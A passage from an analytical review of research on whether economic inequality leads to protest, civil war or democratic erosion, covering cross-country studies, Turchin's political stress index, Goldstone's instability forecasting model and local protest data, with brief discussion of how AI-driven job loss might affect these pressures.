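| Relative power | Less lawful protest by people below the top | No direct prediction, but less protest if owners gain power as workers lose it |
| Justino's framework | Organized violence if groups are hostile and well coordinated, otherwise peaceful or scattered action | Scattered violence if people compete for the remaining jobs, organized violence if they unite against a hostile group |
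| Opportunity cost | No effect unless there is more to loot | More recruits for armed rebellion, with little change in brief protests |
| Threat of revolution | A greater threat once $\theta > \mu$, which rulers meet with transfers, votes or force | A greater threat if lost wages go to the rich or if revolt becomes cheaper to join |
| Thresholds | Anything from no effect to a sudden cascade | The same, depending on whose threshold falls |

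## What comparisons between countries show

Theories disagree about whether a wider income gap should lead to rebellion, resignation or neither. *An Evaluation of “Does Economic Inequality Breed Political Conflict?” Studies* (Lichbach, 1989) reviewed the existing comparisons between countries. Some had found more conflict in unequal countries, some had found less, and some had found no difference. Only one had tried to predict how large the effect would be.

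### From a clear link to no link

Much of the early work was about land. Many scholars thought peasants revolted because a few families owned most of the fields, so they expected land reform to prevent revolts. Others doubted that rural people could organize, and expected land to matter only as part of a country's overall distribution of income. Muller and Seligson (1987), in *Inequality and Insurgency*, tested both ideas against deaths from political violence in each country and concluded that income inequality mattered more. The link between income inequality and these deaths remained after they accounted for repression, separatism and economic development.

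Muller and Seligson's result was sensitive to the choice of statistical method, however. They used the logarithm of deaths. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers who do this usually add a small constant to every count, and the choice of constant matters a lot. If they add 1, a rise from no deaths to 10 counts for about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 11,000. If they add 0.01, the same rise counts as a thousandfold increase. *Inequality and Political Violence Revisited* (Wang, Dixon and colleagues, 1993) is an exchange in which T. Y. Wang argued that logged regressions mislead when the outcome is a count, and used a model designed for counts instead. In Wang's re-analysis, neither income nor land inequality had a significant effect. The main causes of violence were separatism and semi-repressive government, which is often thought to anger people without being able to stop them. Muller, Seligson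 and William Dixon replied with their own replication.

Using data on 71 countries from 1960 to 1985, Alesina and Perotti also found in *Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment* (1996) that inequality made countries less stable. They were mainly interested in growth, and argued that inequality makes people discontented, discontent makes politics unstable, and instability puts off investors. According to an earlier version of the paper, they measured instability with an index of "more or less violent" events. Such an index can't show which form of unrest inequality affects, and opposite effects on two forms could cancel out.

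A few years later, two influential studies of civil war could not distinguish the effect of the Gini coefficient from zero, according to *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch 2011). Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) examined 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999, and James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) examined 127 between 1945 and 1999. Low average income, weak state institutions and inaccessible territory became the standard explanations of civil war. Collier and Hoeffler reasoned, much as McCarthy and Zald had about social movements, that every society may have groups with exaggerated grievances, so grievances can't explain why only some have civil wars. Collier later wrote that he had come to distrust rebels' talk of grievances as self-serving.

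These results are weaker evidence against an effect than they would be with better data. A regression can miss a real effect when the data are poor, and income data were poorest in many of the countries where wars were most common.

### Inequality between groups

Nicholas Sambanis noticed that inequality kept coming up in a two-volume collection of case studies testing Collier and Hoeffler's model, even though the regressions had shown no link between inequality and civil war. He suggested that ethnic and separatist wars should depend on inequality between groups, while inequality between individuals might still matter for popular revolutions. The economist Frances Stewart argued that most civil wars are fought between organized groups, so measures of inequality between individuals measure the wrong thing. In the earlier example of five people, the Gini was 0.40 whether the two groups' average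 incomes were the same or far apart.

Gudrun Østby tested whether inequality between groups is linked to civil war, using household surveys from 39 developing countries. Civil war was more likely where groups differed socially, for example in education, but the evidence for economic differences was weaker. A later study of sub-Saharan Africa by Østby and two colleagues found that both social and economic differences mattered. In *Inequality and political violence* (2013), a review of nearly half a century of research, Østby largely blamed the lack of results on the focus on inequality between individuals. But she also called for more studies, because inequality between groups is hard to measure.

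Cederman and colleagues extended the test to the whole world. They laid a map of where ethnic groups live over a map of economic output in 1990, which let them estimate each group's output per person, $g$, and compare it with the national figure, $G$:

$$\text{inequality} = \left[\ln\left(\frac{g}{G}\right)\right]^2$$

A group at the national average scores zero. Because of the square, a group twice as rich as the average scores the same as a group half as rich as the average.

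The data cover about 450 groups a year from 1991 to 2005, or 6,438 group-years, with 52 outbreaks of civil war. The map's estimates are unreliable for very small groups, so the main results use only groups of at least 500,000 people, which had 42 outbreaks. In the model that also accounts for political exclusion, a group with half or twice the average output has about 2.3 times an average group's odds of entering a civil war. With a third or three times the average, the odds are about eight times as high. Exclusion from national government separately triples the odds. Even so, these larger groups entered a civil war in only about 1 percent of group-years, so most very unequal groups were at peace in most years.

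Rich groups fight too. In Yugoslavia, the Slovenes and Croats, who were among the richest groups, went to war in 1991, and the Kosovo Albanians, who were among the poorest, did so in 1998. A rich group can feel deprived if it thinks it pays too much to support the others, but it may also fight without any sense of grievance, because it can afford to and would be better off alone. Cederman and colleagues favor the grievance explanation but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the mechanism. They reply to Collier and Hoeffler that if grievances were too common to explain anything, inequality and war would not be statistically linked.

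The finding is fairly robust. Leaving out the groups that were already at war in 1990, whose poverty might have resulted from the fighting, barely changes it, and it still holds when oil income is excluded. But it holds only for wars over territory, not for wars over control of the national government. The method can't measure inequality between groups that live side by side, such as the Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda. It also misses much of the difference between regions in countries with poor data, such as Myanmar. Because there were so few outbreaks, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

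The result is better evidence about regions and ethnic groups than about rich and poor people. It would be relevant to automation if job losses fell mainly on one region or ethnic group, but it is weak evidence about a growing gap between the owners of machines and everyone else.

### Revolution, civil war and the internet

Recent studies have found new links between unrest and inequality among individuals. Jörg Baten, an economic historian, points out that there is hardly any reliable income data for the Global South before 1980. He and Laura Radatz therefore combined income data with data on land ownership and height, which historians can trace much further back. Poor children eat worse and get less medical care, so they grow up shorter on average. In the decades before the American Civil War, the height gap between unskilled workers and higher income groups grew from 1.6 to 3.0 centimeters.

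Radatz and Baten applied this measure to 193 countries between 1810 and 2010 and found that civil wars with over 1,000 combat deaths in a year were more likely in more unequal countries. Baten estimates that thirty years of rising inequality have raised the risk of civil war in the United States from 10 to 21 percent (University of Tübingen, *Economic inequality increases risk of civil war*, 2025).

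That number deserves a lot of caution. The study counts wars by decade, so the figure is presumably a risk per decade. The United States had a civil war in one of the twenty decades covered, or 5 percent of them. The estimate for today also relies on two centuries of history in which most countries were poor and agricultural, and few were long-established democracies. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The study also found no measurable effect of economic growth. This seems to count against the idea that people rebel when they have less to lose, but only weakly, because a ten-year average can hide a deep slump.

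Ustyuzhanin, Fain and Korotayev (2025), in *Impact of Economic Inequality on the Probability of Revolutionary Events*, studied revolutions in most of the world's countries from 1995 to 2021. They found that the risk of revolution rises with inequality up to a point and then falls. They argue that it falls because a very rich elite can afford to suppress some opponents and buy off others. Armed revolutions followed this pattern for both income and wealth inequality, but unarmed ones followed it only for wealth. Unequal access to education and health care raised the risk of revolution at every level, perhaps because an elite can't use its own schooling and medical care to buy off opponents.

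Acemoglu and Robinson also expect very unequal societies to rely more on repression, which gives the inverted U some theoretical support. But the right-hand side of the curve depends largely on the few countries that are extremely unequal. An older study, *Economic Development, Sociopolitical Destabilization and Inequality*, suggests that in low- and middle-income countries instability rises steeply once the Gini passes about 0.40. This is compatible with the inverted U only if the curve peaks well above 0.40.

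*Inequality alone doesn't cause civil unrest* (Gholipour and Farzanegan, 2025) covers more than 120 countries from 1996 to 2020 and measures instability mainly with the World Bank's political stability scores, which are based on perceptions. In countries where few people used the internet, inequality was not associated with more instability, and was sometimes associated with less. Once roughly half the population was online, inequality was associated with significantly more instability. Gholipour and Farzanegan suggest that the internet lets poor people see how the rich live and makes protests easier to organize.

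A threshold like this does not mean that something suddenly changes when half the population is online. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra Gini point changes instability by

$$-0.4 + 0.01 \times \text{percent of people online}$$

The effect is then zero at 40 percent and rises steadily from there. If the margin of error is 0.1, the effect becomes statistically significant at 50 percent, although it rises at the same rate before and after that point.

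Other explanations are also possible. Internet use was low almost everywhere in 1996 and much higher in 2020, so a difference between less and more connected countries is partly a difference between earlier and later years. Gholipour and Farzanegan cite the Arab Spring as an example of the internet's influence, but well under half of Egyptians and Tunisians were online in 2011. They also cite Nepal, where about 56 percent of people use the internet and the protests that brought down the prime minister in 2025 began over a ban on social media. Still, the results also held for deaths in conflict and after accounting for youth unemployment. The latter is some evidence that inequality matters separately from joblessness, at least when joblessness is at ordinary levels.

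### Elected leaders who weaken democracy

The best-documented recent finding is about democratic erosion, in which an elected government undermines the courts, the press or elections. It may not apply to riots or rebellion. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes studied 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They identified 23 episodes of erosion in 22 countries, mostly from experts' ratings of how far voters, civil society, courts and legislatures could hold leaders to account.

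Each additional Gini point (on a scale from 0 to 100) raised the odds of erosion by about 7 percent. The model gives a country as equal as Sweden a 4 percent chance of being in an episode of erosion in any given year, compared with 8.4 percent for one as unequal as the United States and 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. These percentages include episodes already under way, because the model counts every year of an episode, and the average episode lasted nine years. The study's 1,922 country-years include only 23 separate episodes, so they contain far less information than 1,922 independent observations would.

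The model distinguishes a country whose democracy is eroding from a stable one about 80 percent of the time, compared with half the time by guessing, using only the Gini, average income and the calendar year. The age of a democracy made no difference, although it used to protect against military coups. The link between inequality and erosion appeared in more than 100 versions of the model and with Gini data from four sources.

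Rau and Stokes think that inequality erodes democracy partly by increasing polarization. People who feel left behind distrust institutions and despise the other party, so they put up with a leader who attacks both. Polarization predicts democratic erosion, but inequality still predicts it when the model includes polarization. In the University of Chicago's *A new book highlights the economic inequality*, Stokes calls income inequality a cause of democratic backsliding, which is a stronger claim than correlations can support.

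The blog post *Economics and/or politics?* (2025) points out that Rau and Stokes did not consider whether a country has a presidential or a parliamentary government. This could matter because Latin America is very unequal and mostly presidential. If presidents can gather power more easily than prime ministers, inequality could appear to cause democratic erosion that actually results from the presidential system.

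One additional model largely addresses this objection by comparing each country only with itself at other times (country fixed effects). A country's constitution rarely changes, so it can't explain why the country eroded in one decade and not another. Inequality remained a significant predictor. But countries that never eroded add no information to this comparison, so the result depends on 22 countries at most. The model also can't rule out that some other change at about the same time as the rise in inequality caused the erosion.

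### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Solt found that people below the top fifth of incomes protested less in unequal European countries, as relative power theory predicts. This doesn't contradict a link between inequality and armed revolt, about which that theory makes no prediction. Cole found that rich people also have stronger civil liberties than poor people in more unequal countries, which would make lawful protest riskier for the poor. But Kołczyńska's result, that most of the protest gap reflects lasting differences between countries, is a reason to doubt that rising inequality would itself reduce protest. (Maps of protest by neighborhood, a newer kind of evidence, avoid some of the problems of comparing whole countries.)

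Another reason is that the Gini may miss the kind of inequality that leads to conflict. Justino notes that some economists think conflict depends on income polarization, meaning how far a society is split into separate camps by income. Suppose six people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. If the poorest three share their incomes equally and the richest three do the same, three people have 20 each and three have 50. The Gini falls from 0.28 to 0.21, but the society is now split into two camps.

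Wealth inequality may also matter more than income inequality. In Rau and Stokes's data, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth predicted democratic erosion slightly better than any measure of income inequality. Jia (2024), a student thesis on 140 countries, found that wealth inequality harmed democracy while income inequality had no significant effect. *Rising Wealth Inequality and Democratic Backsliding across U.S. States*, a preprint, attributes the inconclusive evidence partly to studies that compare countries and look at income instead of wealth. But wealth is even harder to measure than income, because rich people often hide it.

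Timing is a further problem. A country's Gini usually changes slowly, while an uprising can begin within days. Inequality may help explain which countries have uprisings, but it can't explain why one started in March instead of the previous October. Comparing a country with itself over time removes lasting differences in history and institutions, but it also removes most of the differences in inequality. What remains is often mostly measurement error, which makes a real effect look smaller than it is. In the simplest case, the share of the true effect that a regression recovers is

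$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the typical size of real differences in the Gini and $\sigma_e$ is the typical error. Suppose that the error is 3 points. If countries typically differ from one another by 10 points, a comparison between them recovers 92 percent of the effect. If a single country's Gini typically varies by only 2 points over time, a comparison within countries recovers 31 percent. A small result from within countries is therefore compatible with a fairly large true effect, though it isn't evidence of one.

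Conflict can also change inequality. A revolution may redistribute land, and a civil war may ruin one region and enrich another. In Bolivia and Ecuador, incomes became more equal under Evo Morales and Rafael Correa, two of the presidents whom Rau and Stokes classify as eroding democracy. Reverse causation of this kind would make the effect of inequality on democratic erosion look smaller than it is, but where leaders use their power to enrich their friends, it would make the effect look larger.

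Finally, researchers can control for too few other factors or too many. Leaving out the type of constitution could make inequality look more important than it is. But if inequality leads to polarization and polarization leads to erosion, holding polarization constant removes part of inequality's effect. Muller and Seligson's study may have the same problem because it controls for repression, and governments in unequal countries may be more repressive out of fear of the poor. Researchers have to choose which factors to include based on what they already believe about the causes, since they can't determine this by a statistical procedure.

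### The sceptical case

Sceptics think the effects of inequality tend to disappear when studies use stronger methods. In *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, the sociologist Tibor Rutar argues this about democracy. He had expected plenty of evidence that inequality harms democracy, but found only a few studies with inconsistent results. A 2015 paper that did more than most to deal with reverse causation found little evidence of any effect.

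Rutar then ran his own tests with three common ratings of democracy. In a simple comparison, countries where the top 1 percent received more of the income were clearly less democratic. When he compared countries with themselves over time, the results were mixed, and the statistically significant effects were tiny. When he looked only at countries where the top 1 percent received more than 15 or 20 percent of income, he found some sign that inequality harmed democracy, but it was no longer significant once he used inequality from earlier years to reduce the risk of reverse causation. Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no link between inequality and the quality of democracy either, in data on more than 100 countries since 1960.

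Rutar's criticism of Rau and Stokes is partly unfair. He describes their evidence as purely correlational, with too few controls, but doesn't mention that they also compared each country with itself over time. He also used a general rating of democracy, which combines many small changes, while Rau and Stokes looked for leaders who deliberately weakened the checks on their power. Inequality could increase the risk of these attacks and still have little effect on the average rating. Even so, his results are a good reason not to treat the link as established.

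The sceptical case also covers outcomes other than democracy. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), the social scientist Lane Kenworthy said the evidence doesn't support the belief that reducing income inequality would improve all kinds of other outcomes. His work covers rich democracies since the late 1970s, so it is relevant to the United States. It is less relevant to armed revolt, because these countries have had few revolts and none has been as unequal as South Africa. Kenworthy still thinks people should care about inequality for its own sake.

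If inequality leads to unrest by making people discontented, as relative deprivation theory holds, people in unequal places should be less happy. *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, by Nicolas Sommet and colleagues, combined many studies of this question and found no effect on average. Sommet and colleagues rated 80 percent of the studies as at high risk of bias, and had more confidence in the findings of no effect than in the findings of harm. But inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income samples, and with lower well-being where inflation was high. The average may therefore hide real discontent among poorer people or in hard times, where most theories would expect unrest to begin. The studies also measured well-being and mental health, and people can be unhappy without resenting the rich.

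Defenders of the link reply that small effects can still matter when they apply to whole populations, and that some of the more rigorous studies do find a causal effect. *The inequality book that shaped a decade is coming apart*, a critical essay about the bestseller *The Spirit Level*, quotes a review that makes both points. The first point matters especially for unrest, because major uprisings are rare. If one broke out each year in 2 percent of equal countries and 2.5 percent of unequal ones, with 100 countries of each type, the unequal countries would have about 12 more uprisings over 25 years. Those extra uprisings would cause a lot of suffering, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Even with perfect data, a study of all 200 countries over that period would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

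## Attempts to forecast instability

Researchers can adjust a regression until it fits the past, but once they publish a forecast, events can prove it wrong. Some forecasters start from a theory of why states break down and follow one country over decades. Others try hundreds of combinations of predictors and keep the one that best identifies countries about to fail.

### Structural-demographic theory

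The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed structural-demographic theory in 1991 to explain crises such as the English Civil War and the French Revolution. In the basic version, the population grows faster than the demand for workers, so wages lag behind the rest of the economy. Employers and landowners keep the difference, and the number of people rich or educated enough to expect elite positions grows faster than the number of positions. Turchin calls this surplus "elite overproduction" in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013). Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites" and turn against the system. If the state is also deep in debt and widely distrusted, it may be unable to buy off its opponents or defeat them.

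The theory addresses McCarthy and Zald's point that grievances are common but organization is scarce, because frustrated members of the elite can supply the money, skills and leadership that poor people lack. It isn't meant to predict dates. Like Goldstone, Turchin compares revolutions to earthquakes, because pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but the trigger is nearly unpredictable. In Tunisia in 2010, the trigger was a fruit vendor's self-immolation.

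### The political stress index

Turchin measures the pressure with an index that multiplies three components, one each for the population, the elites and the state:

$$\Psi = \text{MMP} \times \text{EMP} \times \text{SFD}$$

The first is mass mobilization potential:

$$\text{MMP} = \frac{1}{w} \times \frac{N_{urb}}{N} \times A_{20-29}$$

Here $w$ is the relative wage, a worker's wage divided by GDP per person. The other terms are the share of the population living in cities, where crowds form more easily, and the share aged 20 to 29, whom Turchin considers easier to radicalize.

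Elite mobilization potential is

$$\text{EMP} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \times \frac{E}{sN}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average elite income divided by GDP per person, $E$ is the number of elites, and $sN$ is the number of government jobs. It rises when elites earn less or when more of them compete for each post.

State fiscal distress is

$$\text{SFD} = \frac{Y}{G} \times (1 - T)$$

or national debt as a share of GDP, times the share of people who don't trust the government.

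The index multiplies its three components, so simultaneous increases compound. If the components rise by 25, 20 and 10 percent, the index rises by 65 percent (1.25 × 1.20 × 1.10 = 1.65), compared with 55 percent if the increases were added. Multiplying also means that a united elite or a solvent, trusted state can keep the index low even when workers are doing badly. This assumption is plausible, but Turchin does not derive it from data. The formula also gives a doubling of the national debt the same weight as a doubling of the share of people in their twenties, though there is no obvious reason to think the two are equally dangerous. The index is meaningful only for tracking changes over time within one country, so no particular level indicates that a revolt is due.

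Unemployment does not appear in the formula. A surplus of workers matters only if it lowers their relative wage, so the index is mostly about inequality and hardly about idleness. The relative wage also affects the index more than once. Nobody counts the elites in the American version. Instead, the model calculates their numbers, relative to the population, from the relative wage:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \mu_0\,\frac{w_0 - w}{w}$$

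When wages $w$ are below $w_0$, the elite grows at a rate set by $\mu_0$. The model then calculates elite income by dividing all income that doesn't go to workers among these elites. The elite component is therefore largely a second, delayed effect of low wages.

### The 2010 forecast

In a 2010 letter to the journal *Nature*, Turchin predicted that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Riots and other collective violence had been declining there for 25 to 40 years.

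Ten years later, *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) checked the prediction against a news-based archive that covers most countries. It looked at peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots, which the archive defines as violent clashes involving more than 100. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain had a similar surge. Demonstrations and riots also increased in France, Italy and Spain, for which no full version of the model existed. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast was accurate.

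Unrest increased as predicted, but it took a milder form than in earlier peaks. After 2010, the United States had five peaceful demonstrations for every riot, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s. The theory is meant to explain revolutions and civil wars, and neither occurred. The data may also exaggerate the increase. Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive's riot counts against a separate American database and found similar broad trends, but the comparison ends in 2010, so it doesn't test the surge that followed.

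### Objections and replies

Some critics suspect that Turchin chose indicators that happened to fit. The blogger Scott Alexander checked whether other series, such as the dollar-pound exchange rate, followed the same cycles. Turchin replied in *Why Theory Is Important* that the theory determines which variables matter and that exchange rates aren't among them. Homicide fell in the 1990s while the index was rising, but Turchin doesn't count this against the theory because murder rates also depend on other things, such as how many people are in prison.

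This reply is only partly convincing. A theory can require a measure of elite competition but leave open whether to count millionaires, law students or candidates for Congress. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who calculated the index for Poland, describe filling gaps in the data with modelling, extrapolation or "an educated guess". The best protection is to use several measures of each variable and check whether they give similar results, as Turchin himself recommends.

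Another objection is that the United States has been through only about one and a half of the long cycles that the theory describes. Turchin answers that he and others developed the theory by studying older societies, and that the United States was a new test case. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used the same cases to build the theory, but say that most later tests used new data.

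However, nearly all the cases on the list are crises, so, like Davies's revolutions, they can't show how often societies under high stress stayed calm. Few researchers have tried to find out. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review, found that of 35 works centered on the theory, only two set out to test it, and one of those was Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment. Many of the others apply the theory to a particular country. *Squeezed from the top*, for example, found that major conflicts in Chile over the past 80 years, including the mass protests of 2019, followed periods when some social groups had outgrown the resources available to them.

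The other test, *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023), found evidence against the theory in American data. A surplus of workers explained about 11 percent of the variation in wage trends between demographic groups from 1980 to 2016, while automation explained 63 percent. The theory predicts that elite incomes will eventually fall as elites multiply, but they rose. Law graduates' incomes dropped to 75 percent of their pre-2008 level by 2011, then climbed to 154 percent by 2019. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an average can hide a large group of disappointed graduates. Georgescu also found that rising inequality accounted for most of the recent increase in the stress index, and that elite overproduction had not predicted instability in recent decades.

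These results cast more doubt on the theory's explanation of why wages lagged than on the index. The formula uses the relative wage regardless of why it fell, so wages held down by machines would affect the index as much as wages held down by a surplus of workers.

The forecast was also easy to meet because it gave no numbers, named no events and covered ten years, and because unrest was so low in 2010 that it had more room to rise than to fall. Turchin and Korotayev reply that slow processes take at least a decade to become visible, and that most commentators at the time expected the opposite. Unrest could have stayed low, but many other explanations predict the same increase. The similar timing in five countries suggests a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, more than five separate build-ups of domestic pressure. Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of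 political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, analyzed 1,590 violent events and found two main cycles. The shorter one had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so simply extending it would also have predicted a peak in about 2020.

Suppose someone had given the theory a 20 percent chance of being right, and thought growing unrest was 90 percent likely if the theory was right and 50 percent likely if it was wrong. After seeing the forecast come true, she should raise her estimate to about 31 percent, so the forecast's success is some evidence for the theory but far from confirms it.

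Turchin has continued to warn about the United States. According to Fortune (2024), he thinks it is in a more dangerous state than Russia, partly because the war in Ukraine has created job vacancies that keep Russian workers happy. This argument is reasonable, though his index doesn't include vacancies. He considers it an open question whether the United States will have "macro-violence", his term for events such as a civil war.

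### If AI closed graduate careers

Guardians of Democracy's *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025) reports that Turchin counts AI's effect on professionals among the pressures that are getting worse. If 100 graduates compete for 80 good positions, 20 miss out. If AI then eliminates a quarter of the positions, 40 miss out, even with the same number of graduates. The theory of elite overproduction would predict more counter-elites, and therefore more capable leaders for any movement of displaced workers. Graduate unemployment before the Arab uprisings is a familiar example.

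The formula gives a different result, at least at first. Suppose that AI reduces workers' share of output from 60 to 50 percent, while the labor force, the number of elites and the state's finances stay the same. The relative wage falls by a sixth, which raises the mass component by 20 percent. But the model treats everything workers don't receive as elite income, so elite income rises by a quarter and the elite component falls by 20 percent. The index therefore falls by 4 percent (1.20 × 0.80 = 0.96). It rises only later, as low wages enlarge the elite. If elite numbers grew by 10 percent, the index would end up about 16 percent higher than at the start. The formula also cannot represent diverging fortunes within the elite, such as a young lawyer losing her career while her firm's partners get richer.

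It is also unclear who belongs to the elite, as Compact complains in its review of *End Times*, Turchin's 2023 book. If the term covers anyone with a degree, much of the workforce counts as aspiring elites, but if it covers only future senators and chief executives, AI may not affect them much. Turchin told the Niskanen Center that mass higher education doesn't make elite overproduction permanent, because the supply of elites didn't greatly exceed the positions available from the New Deal until the late 1970s. Expectations can also adjust. Students who stop expecting a degree to lead to a top job might eventually stop resenting not getting one, but those who have already graduated can't revise their choice.

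Turchin and Korotayev argue that better living standards don't end a period of instability until elite overproduction is also reversed. If they are right, payments to displaced graduates would do less to reduce instability than payments to displaced warehouse workers, because the graduates would still be competing for too few elite positions.

### A model chosen for its accuracy

Goldstone also led a CIA-funded team, which included Ted Gurr, that tried to predict instability without committing to a theory. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) compared each of 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with three stable countries from the same region in the same year, using data from two years before the outbreak. "Instability" here meant civil wars, genocides and the sudden collapse of a democracy or of central authority, but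 not ordinary protests and riots. The team tested many variables and kept four.

The strongest predictor of instability was regime type. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy in which polarized camps fight for total control, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy, with a margin of error from 13 to 101. Infant mortality was the next strongest predictor, and a country at the 75th percentile had nearly seven times the odds of one at the 25th. The other two predictors were armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries and state-led discrimination against a minority. Such discrimination roughly doubled the odds of instability and tripled those of civil war.

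With these four variables, the model correctly classified about 80 percent of both the outbreaks and the stable cases. To simulate real forecasting, Goldstone and colleagues then estimated the model for each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data, and flagged the fifth of countries with the highest estimated risk.

| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
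| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model correctly identified 86 percent of the outbreaks and raised false alarms in 19 percent of the stable cases. Because outbreaks are rare, only 7 percent of the warnings were followed by one. Someone who always predicted stability would have been right 98 percent of the time but would have missed every outbreak. The model is best used to decide which countries to watch. The test was easier than a true forecast because the team had chosen the four variables using data that included 17 of the 21 outbreaks.

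The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the regime measure was circular, because the experts who identify factional politics take some low-level violence into account. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest to the model, the effect of regime type barely changed.

Goldstone's two projects only partly agree. Public debt, urbanization and the share of young people all contribute to the stress index, but they did not improve the forecasting model. The model's best predictor, a bitterly divided political class, does resemble the conflict among elites at the center of his theory.

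### What the missing Gini means

The Gini coefficient did not significantly improve the model either. A country's income distribution apparently adds little to a two-year forecast of instability that already uses its regime type and infant mortality. This is consistent with the Gini's weak results in many cross-country comparisons.

As Goldstone and colleagues put it, "Prediction is not the same as explanation", and their results do not show that inequality has no effect. Like the regressions that control for polarization, a model that includes factional politics misses any effect that inequality has by splitting a country into hostile camps. Infant mortality may also carry some of the same information as the Gini, since it depends on how poor people live, and state-led discrimination is closely related to horizontal inequality. Matching countries within regions removed more of the variation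 in inequality, because very unequal Latin American countries were compared mainly with one another. A good predictor also need not be a cause. Infant mortality predicts instability because it reflects poverty and bad government, and nobody thinks that rebels are fighting about it.

The model offers no evidence about unemployment. The partial list of rejected variables includes economic growth and inflation but no unemployment rate. The model also classified every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy, a low-risk category. A low score for the United States was therefore compatible with Turchin's forecast of more demonstrations and riots.

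### Later tests and the IMF's index

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model predicted instability best in 1995–2004, the period that Goldstone's team had used to test it, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which occurred in autocracies that the model had rated as safe, were only part of the reason. Forecasts of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings had similar problems, including those from the comparison in which the political opportunity model had done best. The paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time, and that successful predictions are uncertain evidence for any theory. Mass displacement of workers by AI would be an especially large change, and past data contain no examples of it for a model to learn from.

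Newer models haven't needed to be more complicated. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) predicted instability one or two years ahead using only regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last outbreak, with no measure of inequality or unemployment.

The closest equivalent for protests and riots comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its economists created the Reported Social Unrest Index in 2020 by counting news articles about unrest in 130 countries each month. They later trained a machine-learning model on more than 340 economic, social and political indicators to predict unrest a year ahead, and it was right about two-thirds of the time. Recent unrest, food prices and the spread of mobile phones were among the most useful predictors.

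A model that is right two-thirds of the time can still give mostly false warnings when unrest is uncommon. If unrest occurs in 100 of every 1,000 country-years, and the model is equally accurate in calm and troubled years, it would catch 67 of the 100 cases and raise 300 false alarms. Fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct.

The index also shows how quickly circumstances can outweigh slow-moving pressures. Reported unrest was high in late 2019, when large protests took place across Latin America. It then fell sharply in the first months of the pandemic, while US unemployment rose to nearly 15 percent and workers in many other countries lost their jobs. Lockdowns and fear of infection kept people at home, and many governments replaced part of the lost pay, so the episode can't show how the same job losses would have affected unrest in normal times.

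## Neighbourhood data, surveys and experiments on felt deprivation

Forecasting models and comparisons between countries mostly use a single number to measure a whole country's income inequality. But people choose whom to compare themselves with, and someone in a very unequal country may live on a street where everyone earns about the same. Some researchers have therefore measured inequality close to people's homes or asked people where they think they stand. Others have run experiments that change how deprived people feel.

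### Rich and poor areas side by side

*Local wealth inequality linked to political protests across the Global South* (Wei, Luca and colleagues, 2026) estimated relative wealth for squares of land 2.4 kilometers wide and matched the estimates to the locations of more than 645,000 protests between 2014 and 2018. Protests were more common where local wealth was more unequal. The link weakened as the area counted as local grew, which one would expect if people mostly react to wealth they can see.

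Wei and colleagues compared places only with others in the same region of a country. These places share a national government, a constitution and much of their history, so those shared factors can't explain the result. This design avoids the problem that Kołczyńska found in European data.

It doesn't rule out differences within a region. In many cities, rich and poor people live closest together near the center, where protesters also go because the ministries, main squares and television cameras are there. The data record where people marched, which may not be where they live. If residents of ten uniformly poor suburbs march to a mixed central district, the data show a protest in an unequal place, although none of the marchers live there.

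This problem could also explain why the link weakens with distance. Two places 5 kilometers apart share none of their surroundings if "local" means within 2 kilometers, but about 94 percent if it means within 50 kilometers. A measure based on the wider circle can hardly distinguish the two places, so it would miss the effect of a parliament building as easily as the effect of rich neighbors.

Each square also covers nearly 6 square kilometers and has only one wealth estimate. The data can therefore show a rich district next to a poor one, but not a rich family and its servants in the same building.

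The strength of the link depends on the country. *Social gaps, perceived inequality and protests*, by Bargain, Jara and Rivera, reports that an earlier draft of the grid study found a positive link in the poorest countries but only weak ones in middle-income and richer countries. The study is therefore a poor guide to the United States or Europe, where Solt found that most people protested less in more unequal countries. Both findings can be true, since a mansion across the road might make people angry, while a national elite that always wins might convince them that protest is pointless.

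### Lockdowns in unequal American counties

The best local evidence from the United States concerns the pandemic. Iacoella, Justino and Martorano (2024), in *Lockdown and Unrest*, examined whether stricter COVID-19 rules led to more protests, and whether any effect depended on a county's inequality before the pandemic. An earlier version, *Do pandemics lead to rebellion?* (2021), used weekly data from January to December 2020.

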